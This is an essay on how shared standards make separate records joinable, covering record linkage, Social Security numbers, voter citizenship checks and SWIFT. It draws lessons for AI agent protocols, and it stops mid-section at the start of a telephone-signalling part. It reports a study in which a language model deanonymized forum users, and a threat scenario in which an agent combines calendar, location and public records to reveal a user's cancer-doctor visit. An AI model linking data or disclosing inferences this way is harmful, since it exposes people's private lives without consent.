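# How shared interface standards make separate data joinable, and what the record implies for AI agent protocols

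## How a shared standard makes separate records joinable

An interface standard is an agreed format or procedure that lets independently built systems exchange data or requests. Examples include the layout of an email message and the numbering plan that lets a phone in Lisbon call one in Osaka. Committees write most of these standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) covers internet protocols, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) covers web pages, 3GPP covers mobile networks, and various foundations, companies and government agencies cover the rest. Each standard-setting body publishes specifications, and systems built to the same specification can connect with each other, usually without their builders having met.

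Standards are useful because they let machines match records kept by different organisations, but this also means that somebody can match those records for any purpose, long after the standard's creators have retired. The American Social Security number began in 1936 as an account number for a pension scheme, and banks, hospitals and credit bureaus later used it to identify people. The question now is whether the standards that connect AI systems to people's files, calendars and mailboxes could be reused in the same way.

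### Two harmless tables

Suppose a company runs car parks and gives each customer an account number. Its gates write a log, with no names in it.

| Account | Car park | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 40318 | Station Road | weekdays, 08:10 |
| 40522 | Hill Street Fertility Clinic | four Tuesdays running, 09:00 |
| 40977 | Stadium | one Saturday, 14:30 |
| 41260 | Riverside Market | most Sundays, 11:00 |

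An employer that pays for staff parking keeps a list of its own.

| Account | Employee | Department |
|---|---|---|
| 40318 | A. Okafor | Accounts |
| 40522 | M. Lindqvist | Sales |
| 40977 | R. Patel | Warehouse |

Neither table is worth stealing on its own, but if the employer matches the rows on the account number, it learns that M. Lindqvist in sales has spent four Tuesday mornings at a fertility clinic, which she may have told nobody at work. Inferring that she is a patient could be wrong, since she may be driving her sister there, and the joined row would look the same in either case.

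The account number here is a join key, a value that appears in two or more datasets and lets someone match records about the same person or thing. Aggregation is combining records from separate sources so that they reveal more than each does alone. In *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, the law professor Daniel Solove (2005) argued that "privacy" is too vague a word to guide lawmakers, and instead named the separate activities that cause problems. One is aggregation, because combined data can reveal facts that people did not expect anyone to know when they handed over the pieces. Another is secondary use, the use of data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. The car-park company logged entries to charge for them, so any other use of the log is secondary. Solove counts secondary use as a problem only where the person has not consented, but the wider sense is more useful for following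 a standard through its history because it includes uses that people agreed to in small print.

Linkability is the degree to which an observer can tell that two records or actions concern the same person or system. Engineers often work with its opposite, unlinkability. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013), the Internet Architecture Board's guide for designers of network protocols, defines two items as unlinkable when an observer cannot tell, with any useful degree of probability, whether they are related. It also defines the anonymity set as the group of people among whom an observer cannot tell a given person apart, and the size of that group depends on what the observer already knows. A stranger reading the gate log would see that account 40522 could belong to any of the company's customers, while the employer would know that it belongs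 to a particular woman in sales.

None of these activities is inherently bad, as Solove himself insists. The employer has to match on the account number to pay the right parking bills, and the harmful join differs from this useful one by a single column.

### Identifier, format, channel

A standard can make data joinable in three ways. The simplest is a shared identifier, as in the parking example. Cooper and colleagues warn that when a person's device keeps presenting the same device number, certificate or email address, whoever receives those messages can link them over time. They give the example of a browser that reconnects to a secure website and sends a session number from its previous visit to save time on setup. Anyone monitoring the connection who sees that number unencrypted can tell that the two visits belong together. Social Security numbers can link records in the same way across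 a whole country.

A shared record format lets a program join records that have no common ID number. If every hospital stores surname, birth date, sex and postcode as separate fields with the same meanings, a program can compare two hospitals' files field by field. None of these fields names a person on its own, but a few of them together often identify one, so statisticians call them quasi-identifiers. The standard fields of American health records are an important example.

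A shared channel also brings separate data together, because its operator already handles every party's messages and doesn't need to persuade anyone to hand over a file. Cooper and colleagues observe that an intermediary often needs only a little information to route a message. In practice it tends to see far more, because end-to-end encryption of everything is hard to deploy, adds overhead, and sometimes conflicts with business or legal requirements. SWIFT, the network that carries payment instructions between banks, became a point of collection when American investigators turned to it after September 2001.

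Real systems combine the three. For example, an online advertising auction sends a phone's identifier in a standard message format through an exchange that serves thousands of bidders.

### Exact matching and matching by weight of evidence

People wanted to join records before computers could do it. In 1946, Halbert Dunn wrote, "Each person in the world creates a Book of Life." *(Almost) all of entity resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2022) cites the passage as one of the earliest references to record linkage, the process of assembling that book's pages into a volume.

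Joining two files is simple when both hold the same reliable key. Exact (or deterministic) matching pairs two records if and only if the chosen fields agree. Sweden has given every permanent resident a personal identity number since 1947. Researchers use it to connect national registers of hospital patients, cancers, births and causes of death, according to *Managing Patient Identity Across Data Sources* (2014), a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ).

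Without a shared identifying number, small differences between records can make exact matching fail. In *Probabilistic record linkage*, Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues (2015) made up two files listing the same four people and matched them on first and last name. They found only one pair, because "Steele" had lost a letter, "Ben-Shlomo" had lost a hyphen, and "Ashley" had become "ASH". *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* points out, in discussing British hospital records, that rules demanding full agreement miss true pairs but seldom link different people, because two people rarely share a whole set of details by chance. Who is harmed by a missed match depends on how the records are used. Binette and Steorts describe a Georgia law that required voter registrations to match other official records exactly, so a typing error or an outdated record could put a citizen's registration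 on hold.

The alternative is to treat each field as evidence. Fellegi and Sunter, two statisticians at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics, formalized this idea in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). They assign each field two probabilities. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field agrees when two records belong to the same person, and it falls below 1 only because of errors and changes such as a house move. The second, *u*, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. Agreement multiplies the odds of a match by *m*/*u*, and disagreement multiplies them by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*). Fellegi and Sunter use the logarithms of these ratios as weights, which can be added across fields.

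Here is a pair of records from two files, with invented but plausible figures.

| Field | Result | *m* | *u* | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | agrees | 0.95 | 0.00004 | 23,750 |
| Postcode | agrees | 0.80 | 0.0005 | 1,600 |
| Sex | agrees | 0.98 | 0.5 | 1.96 |
| Surname | disagrees | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

The product is about 7.5 million, but the odds of a match before comparing any fields are very low. If both files cover the same 100,000 people, there are ten billion possible pairs and only 100,000 true ones, so the odds that a randomly chosen pair matches are about 1 to 100,000. Multiplying those odds by the product gives roughly 75 to 1 in favour of the two records belonging to one person, in spite of the surname. Without the postcode, the odds would be about 21 to 1 against, so one more comparable field makes an unlikely match very likely.

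Agreement on a rare value is stronger evidence that two records match than agreement on a common one. Sayers and colleagues imagine two files that list the same ten people, seven called Smith and three called Sayers. Forty-nine pairs of records agree on Smith, but 42 of them join different people. Nine pairs agree on Sayers, and six of them join different people. Agreement on Smith multiplies the odds of a match by 0.7/0.42, or about 1.7, and agreement on Sayers multiplies them by 0.3/0.06, or 5.

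The analyst sets two thresholds for the totals. Pairs above the upper one are links, pairs below the lower one are non-links, and a clerk reviews the possible links in between. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any two error rates fixed in advance, ranking pairs by this ratio leaves the fewest for the clerk to review. The simple version of the method assumes that fields err, or agree by chance, independently of one another, which is often untrue. Sayers and colleagues note that two records with the same postcode will probably also show the same street, so treating the two matches as independent counts some of the evidence twice.

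### What a standard adds, and what it does not

All this requires both files to have the same fields and fill them in alike, which a shared format provides for in advance. A shared format also makes the job practical when there are ten billion possible pairs to score. Analysts first sort records into blocks that agree on, say, birth date, and compare only within each block. This works only if both files write birth dates in a comparable way.

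Grannis, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the effect of data standardization and validation on patient matching accuracy*, tested how standard formats affect the matching of patient records. They ran a Fellegi–Sunter program with and without standard formats on data that included 50,000 pairs of records from two neighbouring American hospital systems, where manual review had established which pairs were true matches. In one block, putting addresses into the postal service's form when surnames were already standardised raised the share of true matches found from 81.3% to 91.6%. In the same block, standardising addresses also lowered by 11.6 points the share of non-matches that the program correctly rejected. Standard formats for telephone numbers, birth dates and Social Security numbers did not improve matching, because the rules changed only the punctuation of telephone numbers and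 altered few of the dates and Social Security numbers. When the researchers chose their threshold by a different criterion, standardising made no difference for any field. So a common format does help a join, but mostly where people would otherwise write the same thing in many ways.

Records can also be joined without a shared standard. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) joined records that had no common key or format. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names and handles, then gave a language model with web search a summary of what each person had written. The model identified 226 of them correctly and 25 incorrectly, for $1 to $4 a profile. In a larger test that matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, a four-stage program found 45.1%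 of the true pairs while keeping 99% of its answers correct, compared with 0.1% of the pairs for an adaptation of older matching techniques.

People who link their accounts in public are easier to find than people who are hiding, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, so the recall figures probably overstate how well the method works. Their explanation of the result matters more than the exact figures. The model uses the same clues a skilled investigator would, but at lower cost. In the first of four stages, a model turns unstructured posts into a structured summary of demographics, interests and incidental disclosures. This summary is in effect a record format, created after the fact by the party that wants to join the records. A standard does this work in advance for everyone, so later users don't have to repeat it. A body that designs its standard carefully can therefore prevent the easiest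 joins, but not all of them.

### What standards give in return

If ten applications each need to reach twenty data sources, connecting them without a standard takes two hundred connectors. With a standard, each party writes only its own end, for a total of thirty. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) makes this argument for AI, saying that firms in supply chain and finance had to repeat the same integration work for every new vendor. The foundation hosts several of the standards in question and is hardly neutral, but the arithmetic is sound. A standard also helps competition. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) describes how customers can swap one supplier for another based on cost or performance, which makes them harder to overcharge.

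In medicine, joinable records make patients safer. Grannis and colleagues report that when a patient's history is scattered across systems that cannot match it, doctors make decisions without the full record, care is delayed, and public health reports have gaps. The United States has no national patient number, largely because of privacy objections. AHRQ's guide describes those objections, but also cites research arguing that a single number would improve privacy by reducing the number of points where people access patient data. Sweden takes a middle course, in which an ethics board reviews each study before researchers receive any data, and usually allows the linkage on condition that serial numbers replace the identity numbers in the combined file.

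### Uses nobody designed for

Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that protocols outlive their design, that other people deploy them, and that a protocol that is harmless on its own can create new risks inside a larger system. Their guidelines ask designers to think about the systems around a protocol, "but not to imagine every possible deployment scenario."

An undesigned use is one that the documents launching a standard do not list among its purposes, and that works with the standard exactly as written. An employer who compares a gate log with the staff list qualifies, but a thief who breaks in to copy the log does not. The term does not imply that a use is good or bad. It covers computerised epidemiology, for example, which the Swedish officials of 1947 can hardly have had in mind. An undesigned use may still have been foreseen, since a critic may predict a use that the designers left out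 of their plans.

### AI agents and their protocols

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through other software. An agent asked to arrange a trip might read a calendar, search for flights and send an email, deciding at each step what to do next.

AI agents need connections to data and tools, and a tool protocol standardises them. The main one is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released as an open standard in November 2024. An application called the host runs the model and connects it to MCP servers, which are programs that offer data or actions. Under MCP's design principles, a server should not be able to see into other servers, and the full conversation stays with the host. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 agent tools in which tools that change something in the world, rather than only reading it, rose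 from 27% to 65% of usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

An agent messaging protocol connects agents to one another. Google launched the best known, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Other agents read the card and can delegate tasks to that agent, even if a different company runs it.

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems built on MCP, describes a scenario much like the car-park tables. An agent has access to a user's calendar, which shows a two o'clock appointment with a Dr Chen, and to location data, which places the user in a medical building. Public records list Dr Chen as an oncologist. When asked an innocent question about the appointment, the agent discloses that the user visited a cancer doctor. The three sources have no account number in common, but the same agent reads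 all three and its model matches them. *MCP-38* recommends requiring the user's explicit consent before an agent combines sources, though this would interrupt many of the tasks people use agents for.

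## Social Security numbers, 1936 to 2026

American government agencies have a common key for nearly every adult, the Social Security number, so unlike the agent in the oncologist example, they rarely need a model to match their files. The number became that key through a series of small decisions that mostly made sense at the time.

### An account number for 26 million workers

The Social Security Act of 1935 created benefits based on a worker's earnings over a whole career. The Social Security Board therefore had to credit wage reports from many employers to the right account for half a century or more. Many of the 26 million workers shared a name, so the Board numbered the accounts. Under a tax regulation of 5 November 1936, each employee applied for an "account number" and reported it to the employer, who put it on the tax return. The number had to be short enough for the punched-card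 machines of the day, and nine digits left room for growth.

The fullest early account of how the number spread beyond the pension scheme is *The Social Security Number as a Standard Universal Identifier*, a chapter of *Records, Computers, and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), which an advisory committee wrote for the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW). The committee found it ironic that the Social Security Board itself took the first step. In January 1937 the states were setting up unemployment insurance and needed a way to number workers. The Board decided that all of them should use the Social Security number, and many people whom the pension scheme did not cover received one. It is hard to blame the Board, since a separate system for each state would have cost more and helped nobody at the time.

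In 1943 the Civil Service Commission wanted numbers for federal employees. President Roosevelt responded with Executive Order 9397, which required any agency setting up a new system of permanent account numbers for people to use Social Security numbers exclusively. He gave economy and orderly administration as his reasons. The committee found no evidence that the order had any practical effect before 1961. The Civil Service Commission itself could not get the money to assign the numbers, and waited eighteen years to do so.

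The main push for wider use of the number came from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which decided in 1961 to identify taxpayers by it. Congress amended the tax code so that the IRS could demand an identifying number on any return or statement, and a bank that reported a customer's interest now needed the customer's number. In 1964 the Social Security Administration, the Board's successor, agreed to number pupils from the ninth grade up if their school asked. Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, built its claim numbers on the Social Security number after 1965, and veterans' hospitals began filing patients under it in 1966. Congress later blocked a separate national number for patients. Credit bureaus came to rely on the Social Security number more slowly, alongside names and addresses. *The Story of the Social Security Number* (2009), the agency's own history, describes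 it as a nearly universal identifier that businesses use to track people's finances.

No law forbade all this, though many Americans believed one did because for years the cards bore the words "NOT FOR IDENTIFICATION". The words were a warning that a card did not prove who was holding it.

### Eight tests for a universal identifier

The HEW committee defined a standard universal identifier as a systematically assigned label that in theory distinguishes one person from all others. It set out eight criteria and measured the Social Security number against them.

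| Criterion | Requirement | The Social Security number in 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | One number per person and one person per number | More than 4.2 million people had two or more, and some numbers had several users |
| Permanence | No change during a person's life | Met in almost all cases |
| Ubiquity | Everyone has one | Nearly all adults, far fewer teenagers and children |
| Availability | Anyone who needs it can obtain or verify it | The agency verified numbers for some users and refused others |
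| Indispensability | People have reasons to remember and report it correctly | Growing, though some people gained by omitting or falsifying it |
| Arbitrariness | It contains no information | It encoded the state of issue |
| Brevity | As short as possible | Three places longer than a mix of letters and digits would need for 500 million people |
| Reliability | A built-in way to detect errors | None |

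Some people used the same number by mistake. In 1938, shops across the country sold wallets containing a sample card with the number 078-05-1120, and many buyers took it for their own. In 1943 the records listed 5,755 wage earners under it. Three decades later it was still turning up at least ten times a quarter, and the agency knew of more than twenty other "pocketbook" numbers.

A Social Security number has no check digit, so a copying mistake usually produces another number that looks valid. The committee's example shows how to calculate a check digit for 1463. Multiplying each digit by its position and adding the products gives 1 + 8 + 18 + 12 = 39. Adding the digits of 39 gives 12, and adding the digits of 12 gives 3, which goes on the end to make 14633. If a clerk swaps two digits and types 14363, the last digit will not match, because the check digit for 1436 is 6.

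The committee concluded that the Social Security number only approximated a universal identifier, but its defects did little to stop anyone from joining records. Under Fellegi and Sunter's weights, agreement on a nine-digit number is very strong evidence of a match, even if several million people have two numbers. The defects lead to mistakes about particular people, who are seldom in a position to notice them.

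Supporters of a universal identifier wanted more accurate merging of records, less duplication, and one number for each person instead of many. The committee accepted these practical advantages and did not oppose the idea in the abstract. It still recommended against any such identifier "now or in the foreseeable future", and against any national identification format, with or without the Social Security number, that would make uncontrolled linkage more likely. It wanted safeguards in place and proven first, because each new use of the number increased the incentive to link files, while the people in those files had no way to object, correct an entry, or in most cases learn that anyone had linked them. The committee also saw that the country could acquire a universal identifier without anyone deciding to create one, because each office that picked the number "because it is available" brought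 it closer.

### The Privacy Act and the uses it left alone

Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974. The act bars federal agencies from disclosing certain personal records without the person's consent, and requires them to publish notice of their record systems and invite comment on changes. The widest exception to the consent rule lets an agency disclose records for a "routine use", meaning one compatible with the purpose of collection, as long as the agency announces it beforehand.

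Section 7 of the Privacy Act of 1974 makes it unlawful for any federal, state or local agency to deny someone a right or benefit for refusing to give a Social Security number. An agency that asks for the number must explain whether giving it is mandatory, what authority the agency has to ask, and how it will use the number. The prohibition does not apply where a federal statute requires disclosure, or to a record system that was operating before 1 January 1975 if a statute or regulation of that period already required the number to verify identity. Section 7 has never applied to private companies.

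Three years later the Privacy Protection Study Commission, which Congress had set up under the act, reported the results in *Personal Privacy in an Information Society* (1977). It found that most federal agencies could cite some authority from before 1975 for using the number and carried on as before. A few state and local agencies had no such authority and stopped using it. Then the Tax Reform Act of 1976 let states demand the number for taxes, public assistance, driving licences and vehicle registration, mainly to find parents who owed child support and to compare state with federal tax returns. The commission concluded that the two acts together "essentially preserved the status quo".

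It also explained why a stricter rule would have been expensive. If even a handful of people could refuse, an agency would have to build a second labelling system and program its computers to handle both, at about the same cost as if everyone had refused. Design choices for an identifier can become much more expensive once every file depends on it. Exempting existing systems avoided that cost, but those systems already held most of the records.

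The commission did not think a stricter rule would help much. It regarded the number as a stand-in for the real problem, the exchange of records, and pointed to large systems that matched people without it. TRW Credit Data, a credit bureau with about 50 million records, relied mainly on name, address, postcode and age. The National Driver Register, which tracked suspended licences, started from name and birth date, then used sex, height, weight and eye colour to separate similar people. The commission therefore expected a ban on the number to inhibit exchanges, including those everyone wanted, only until organisations found another way to match records.

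This is partly right. The driver register handled 94,000 inquiries a day, which produced 3,500 possible matches, but only 900 of those were probable enough to send to a state. A reliable shared number removes most of that sifting, and when matching is easier it happens more often. Austria later took a middle course between a ban and a single number for everything by giving each sector of government a different identifier for the same person.

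The commission had doubts about bans, and it also argued in favour of matching records. The IRS might hold records on a hundred men called Arthur Klein, and a credit bureau that attaches a debt to the wrong one can cause him months of trouble. Fairness therefore depends partly on accurate identification. The commission distinguished identification, which finds a person's record, from authentication, which confirms that a person is who he claims to be, and noted that organisations used the Social Security number for both. The number is a poor password because dozens of offices hold it. In 2017 thieves took the Social Security numbers of more than 140 million people from the credit bureau Equifax.

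The commission made four recommendations, and Congress followed the easiest, which was to keep section 7. The commission also asked the president to stop agencies from citing the 1943 order as authority for new demands, but President Bush did not make use of the number under the order optional until 2008. It recommended an independent body to monitor private use of the number, but Congress never created one. Finally, it recommended that the government take no step towards a universal label or a central population register until safeguards had proved effective. It warned that the files of the Social Security Administration or the IRS would become such a register unless somebody consciously decided otherwise.

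### Citizenship checks by Social Security number

In March 2025 President Trump signed two orders relevant to that warning. The 20 March order, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, directed agency heads to give designated officials full access to unclassified records, share those records between agencies, and remove internal rules that prevented this. It also called for data from state programmes that receive federal money. The stated reason, that separate files hide overpayments and fraud, is true. These silos are also the separations between record systems that the 1973 committee wanted to keep until safeguards existed.

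Five days later, Trump issued the other order, on elections. It directed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to give state and local officials a way to check voters' citizenship, and the Social Security Administration to open its records for that purpose. DHS already ran Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), which Congress had created in 1986 to confirm the immigration status of people applying for public benefits. As the D.C. Circuit described the old system in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), an agency generally asked about one person at a time and supplied an immigration identifier such as an alien registration number. Agencies could not search by Social Security number, and they could not ordinarily confirm the citizenship of anyone born in the United States, because DHS had no file on them.

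The new version works on whole voter rolls. A state uploads names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers, and DHS passes them to the Social Security Administration. That agency compares each entry with its file and reports separately whether the number, the name and the birth date match, along with indicators of citizenship, death and foreign birth. If the state supplied only part of a number and the agency finds the person, the agency also sends DHS the full nine digits for the department's records. DHS then returns a result to the state. If DHS cannot confirm citizenship, the state must contact the voter and ask for proof.

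Switching the search key from alien registration numbers to Social Security numbers extended searches from people with immigration files to nearly every adult in the country. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the government had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens.

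Some of those flags were correct. PolitiFact reported that Polk County in Florida confirmed 69 noncitizens and removed them from its roll, and that Alachua County removed nine, three of whom had voted in the previous four years. The search also found more than 330,000 names of dead people, according to The Washington Times (2026). Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, a group that favours tighter checks, told the newspaper that the country needed a system to tell citizens from noncitizens, at least for voting, and that the government should also link IRS data.

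### How often a flag is wrong

U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, the part of DHS that runs SAVE, reported 98% accuracy to Congress for 2025, down from 99% the year before, and cut its target from 99% to 97%. The figure covers only manual checks, which employees carry out when the records disagree with someone who claims to be a citizen. It does not measure how likely flagged voters are to be noncitizens, which an election clerk with a list of them needs to know.

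Texas offers the best evidence on the system's error rate. It ran more than 18 million voters through the system, which flagged 2,724 as potential noncitizens. *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges* (Knutson, 2026), published by a voting-rights site hostile to the programme, uses the state's own count to show that at least 578 of the 2,724, or 21%, were citizens. *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the state had referred 117 people for investigation. Even if all 117 came from the same list, neither count covers the remaining 2,000 or so people, so the true error rate could be much higher than 21%. An examination of the system, covered by News From The States in *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters, report finds 1 in 5 are citizens* (2026), put the share of citizens at 22%.

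Local counts vary widely. The Texas Tribune found that more than half of the flagged voters in Boone County, Missouri, were citizens. The Washington Times published conflicting figures for Travis County, Texas. In May it reported that 65 of 97 flagged voters had already proved their citizenship to the state, and in June it gave the share as one-fourth.

The 578 confirmed mistakes in Texas are about three in every 100,000 registered voters, a figure defenders can cite, and one in five of the people flagged, a figure critics can cite. The two rates differ so much because noncitizens are rare on voter rolls. Suppose a roll of 18 million includes 2,000 noncitizens, and the system flags all of them, plus one citizen in 30,000 because of outdated records. It would wrongly flag 600 citizens, or 23% of its list. If the roll included only 200 noncitizens, the same 600 errors would be 75% of the list.

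In the typical error, the number identifies the right person but the record is out of date, so better matching would not fix it. The Texas Tribune cites audits showing that Social Security's citizenship data is often old or incomplete, particularly for people who naturalised. The agency collected this data to run a benefits scheme, where a missing update seldom mattered.

Voters wrongly flagged as noncitizens can lose their registration. *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful* (Joffe-Block, 2026) describes Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa and became a citizen as a teenager when his parents naturalised. Texas flagged him, and the county took him off the roll after he did not answer its letter in time. He renewed his passport, showed it to officials, and voted in the spring of 2026. In July the state told counties to immediately reinstate anyone they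 had removed who had already shown proof of citizenship to its public safety department (Contreras, 2026, *Texas finds some registered voters wrongly flagged as noncitizens*).

### The courts

The League of Women Voters, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and others sued over the SAVE overhaul in September 2025. DHS and the Social Security Administration had changed the system without first publishing Privacy Act notices. They published the notices after the lawsuit began, received tens of thousands of negative comments, and kept the overhauled system as it was. On 22 June 2026, in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the overhaul violated the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, and blocked it. She wrote that Congress had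 put protections in place decades ago against exactly this kind of centralised data. Mares and von Spakovsky (2026), in *Another activist federal judge ignores federal law to ensure aliens can vote*, defended the system and reported that another federal judge was already ordering DHS to disregard her.

On 4 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one against suspending the ruling during the government's appeal, partly because the government had raised its central arguments only after losing in the lower court. *D.C. Circuit Keeps SAVE Block Amid Clashing Court Orders* (Smith, 2026) summarises the dissent by Judge Katsas, who argued that SAVE returned information about people whom the states had already identified and did not give the states Social Security numbers. That is a fair description of what the states receive, but it leaves out the full numbers that DHS receives for its own files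 when a state has sent only four digits.

On 25 September the Supreme Court, in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), put Judge Sooknanan's order on hold. The majority accepted that the plaintiffs could probably sue, because one member's Social Security record still did not show her naturalisation and she would probably have had to prove her citizenship again. But it thought they would probably lose because of a 1996 immigration law. Under that law, "notwithstanding any other provision" of federal, state or local law, no government body or official may restrict the sending of citizenship or immigration information to DHS, and DHS must answer state inquiries about anyone's status. The majority read this as overriding the older confidentiality rules. Justice Jackson, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, replied that the 1996 law restrains officials and agencies,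 not confidentiality statutes. She also argued that burdening even a few lawful voters outweighed any harm to the government from waiting.

If the majority's reading holds, a sentence that Congress wrote for immigration enforcement in 1996 overrides the protection it wrote in 1974. Federal law still bars states from systematically removing voters within 90 days of a federal election, so the ruling's immediate effect was to let officials check individuals before the November midterms. The ruling also let the administration resume using SAVE for a larger project. Under an executive order of 31 March 2026, DHS is to compile a list of the citizens eligible to vote in each state, which comes close to the register that the 1977 commission feared. The Supreme Court decided only whether the system could run during the appeal, which it left to the D.C. Circuit.

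## Bank and telephone messaging networks, 1973 to 2026

A government can combine records from thousands of organisations without a common identity number if a single company carries all their messages. For international payments, that company is SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication. In 1973, 239 banks from 15 countries founded it as a cooperative in Belgium to replace telex. Each bank had worded its telex payment instructions in its own way, and a clerk at the receiving end had to interpret them. SWIFT carries only the instructions, and the banks then make the payments by adjusting the accounts they hold with one another.

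### What a payment message contains

SWIFT gave its members numbered fields that any member's computer could read. The table shows part of the customer payment message, filled in for M. Lindqvist, the saleswoman in the parking example.

| Field | Meaning | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Sender's reference | LQ-7731 |
| 32A | Date, currency and amount | 9 March 2004, EUR 1,850 |
| 50 | Paying customer | M. Lindqvist, with her address and account number |
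| 59 | Receiving customer | Hill Street Fertility Clinic, with its account number |
| 70 | Payment details | "Treatment, second instalment" |

The receiving bank needs most of this information to credit the right account, and money-laundering rules require banks to know who is paying. Fields 59 and 70 would be better evidence about those Tuesday mornings than the gate log.

To deliver a message, SWIFT needs much less, only the identities of the sending and receiving banks. But it kept a copy for 124 days, in case a bank lost a message or disputed one. Until the end of 2009 it held the messages on two identical servers, one in Europe and one in the United States, according to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022). A second site protects a network against fires and power cuts, but the American one also put the record of a German firm's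 payment to an Italian supplier within reach of American law. A company that relayed Agent2Agent messages between other firms' AI agents, and kept copies, would put its customers in the same position.

### The subpoenas

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury set up the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program and served SWIFT with administrative subpoenas, which an agency can issue without a judge's approval, for messages on its American server. SWIFT says the subpoenas covered a subset of the messages that its US branch held. The Treasury stored the messages it received and searched them for suspects afterwards, so its copy inevitably included payments by many people whom nobody suspected, and neither SWIFT nor the banks told them their data had been shared.

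In June 2006 The New York Times and other American newspapers revealed the programme, and President Bush called the disclosure "disgraceful". The Treasury argued that the data helped the United States and other countries identify financiers of terrorism and map their networks, according to *SWIFT en het American Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*. In September the Belgian privacy commission found that SWIFT had violated European privacy rules. Prime Minister Guy Verhofstadt said that American and European law put the company in a conflicting position. He also said that his government would not go to court to stop the transfers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Belgian Panel Finds SWIFT Deal With U.S. Violates EU Privacy Law*.

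The legal dispute was over whether SWIFT was a controller or a processor of personal data. Under European law, a controller decides why and how to use the data, while a processor handles it on someone else's instructions. SWIFT considered itself the banks' processor, but most European authorities disagreed, according to IAPP (2009), a review from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. They held that SWIFT was a controller, alone or jointly, and that it broke the law by sending the data to its American centre and disclosing it there. SWIFT replied that the Belgian commission had no power over the Treasury, and so had made SWIFT responsible for what the Treasury did with the data. This objection has some merit, but a company's choice of where to store everyone's messages matters more than most of its customers' instructions.

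After a longer investigation, the commission concluded in December 2008 that SWIFT complied with Belgian law and had to obey lawful American subpoenas, according to Swift (2008). The opinions issued over the previous two and a half years had not stopped the transfers.

### Moving the data, and the agreement that followed

On 1 January 2010 SWIFT divided its network into a European and an American processing zone. After that, messages between European banks stayed in Europe, where a subpoena served in the United States no longer reached them, so the US Treasury had to ask the European Union for access.

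In November 2009, EU governments signed an interim agreement with Washington. The European Parliament, which had gained a veto over such treaties only weeks earlier, rejected it in February 2010 by 378 votes to 196. Parliament approved a revised text in July, and this took effect on 1 August. Under the revised agreement, the Treasury sends each request for data to both SWIFT and Europol, the EU's police agency. SWIFT hands over the data only after Europol confirms that the request is as narrow as possible. Treasury analysts must record a link to terrorism before they can run a search, and overseers, one of them appointed by the European Commission, can block the search.

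Europol's supervisory body, a panel of national data protection authorities, inspected four requests that Europol had checked and reported in March 2011 that they described broad types of data in abstract terms. Europol had also received much of the supporting information orally, according to *Implementation of the SWIFT agreement under review* by EDRi, an association of digital rights groups. In the same month, the Commission announced that both sides had implemented all the relevant elements of the agreement, according to Eurasia Review's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*. After its second inspection, the supervisory body noted that Europol neither sees the data nor knows how much of it SWIFT sends, according to Statewatch's *EU-USA*. In 2015 it still saw a "massive, regular, data transfer" and a clear tension between narrow requests and the nature of the programme, according to a passage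 that Statewatch reproduces.

Europol's own work improved. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2019), examined six recent requests and judged that Europol handled them well. But Europol was taking the Treasury's word on the central question of which countries and message types the Treasury needed. The Treasury decides this by auditing the data every year, and it did not show Europol the analysis. Nor did anyone check that Europol and SWIFT had received the same request.

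The sixth joint review, which the Commission published in 2022, covers the three years to November 2021. The Treasury made 33 requests. Europol took an average of two days over each and did not need to ask for more information. Treasury analysts ran 29,807 searches. The overseers verified them all, queried 697 and blocked 114, about one in 260, as too broad. European authorities submitted 508 search requests and received 47,845 leads in response, and the Treasury volunteered another 10,884. The Commission credits the data with an important role in investigating the terrorist attack in Vienna. It is harder to tell how many of the leads were useful, because the Treasury says it often gets no feedback on them.

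The checks work, but mostly on data that has already crossed the Atlantic. The Treasury still keeps the volume secret, arguing that disclosure could help terrorists work out which messages to avoid. The limits on collection are more modest. The Treasury neither requested nor received messages from Europe's common scheme for euro transfers, and it removed two message types that had produced few useful leads. Moving the data probably changed more than any other response since 2006, because without the move the Treasury would not have needed an agreement and Parliament would have had nothing to reject. Messages in the American zone are still subject to the Treasury's orders.

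### How an ordinary query locates a telephone

Telephone operators also have a messaging network, Signalling System No. 7 (SS7), whose specification their international standards body published in 1980. It carries the messages operators use to set up calls, deliver texts and serve one another's customers abroad, but not the conversations themselves.

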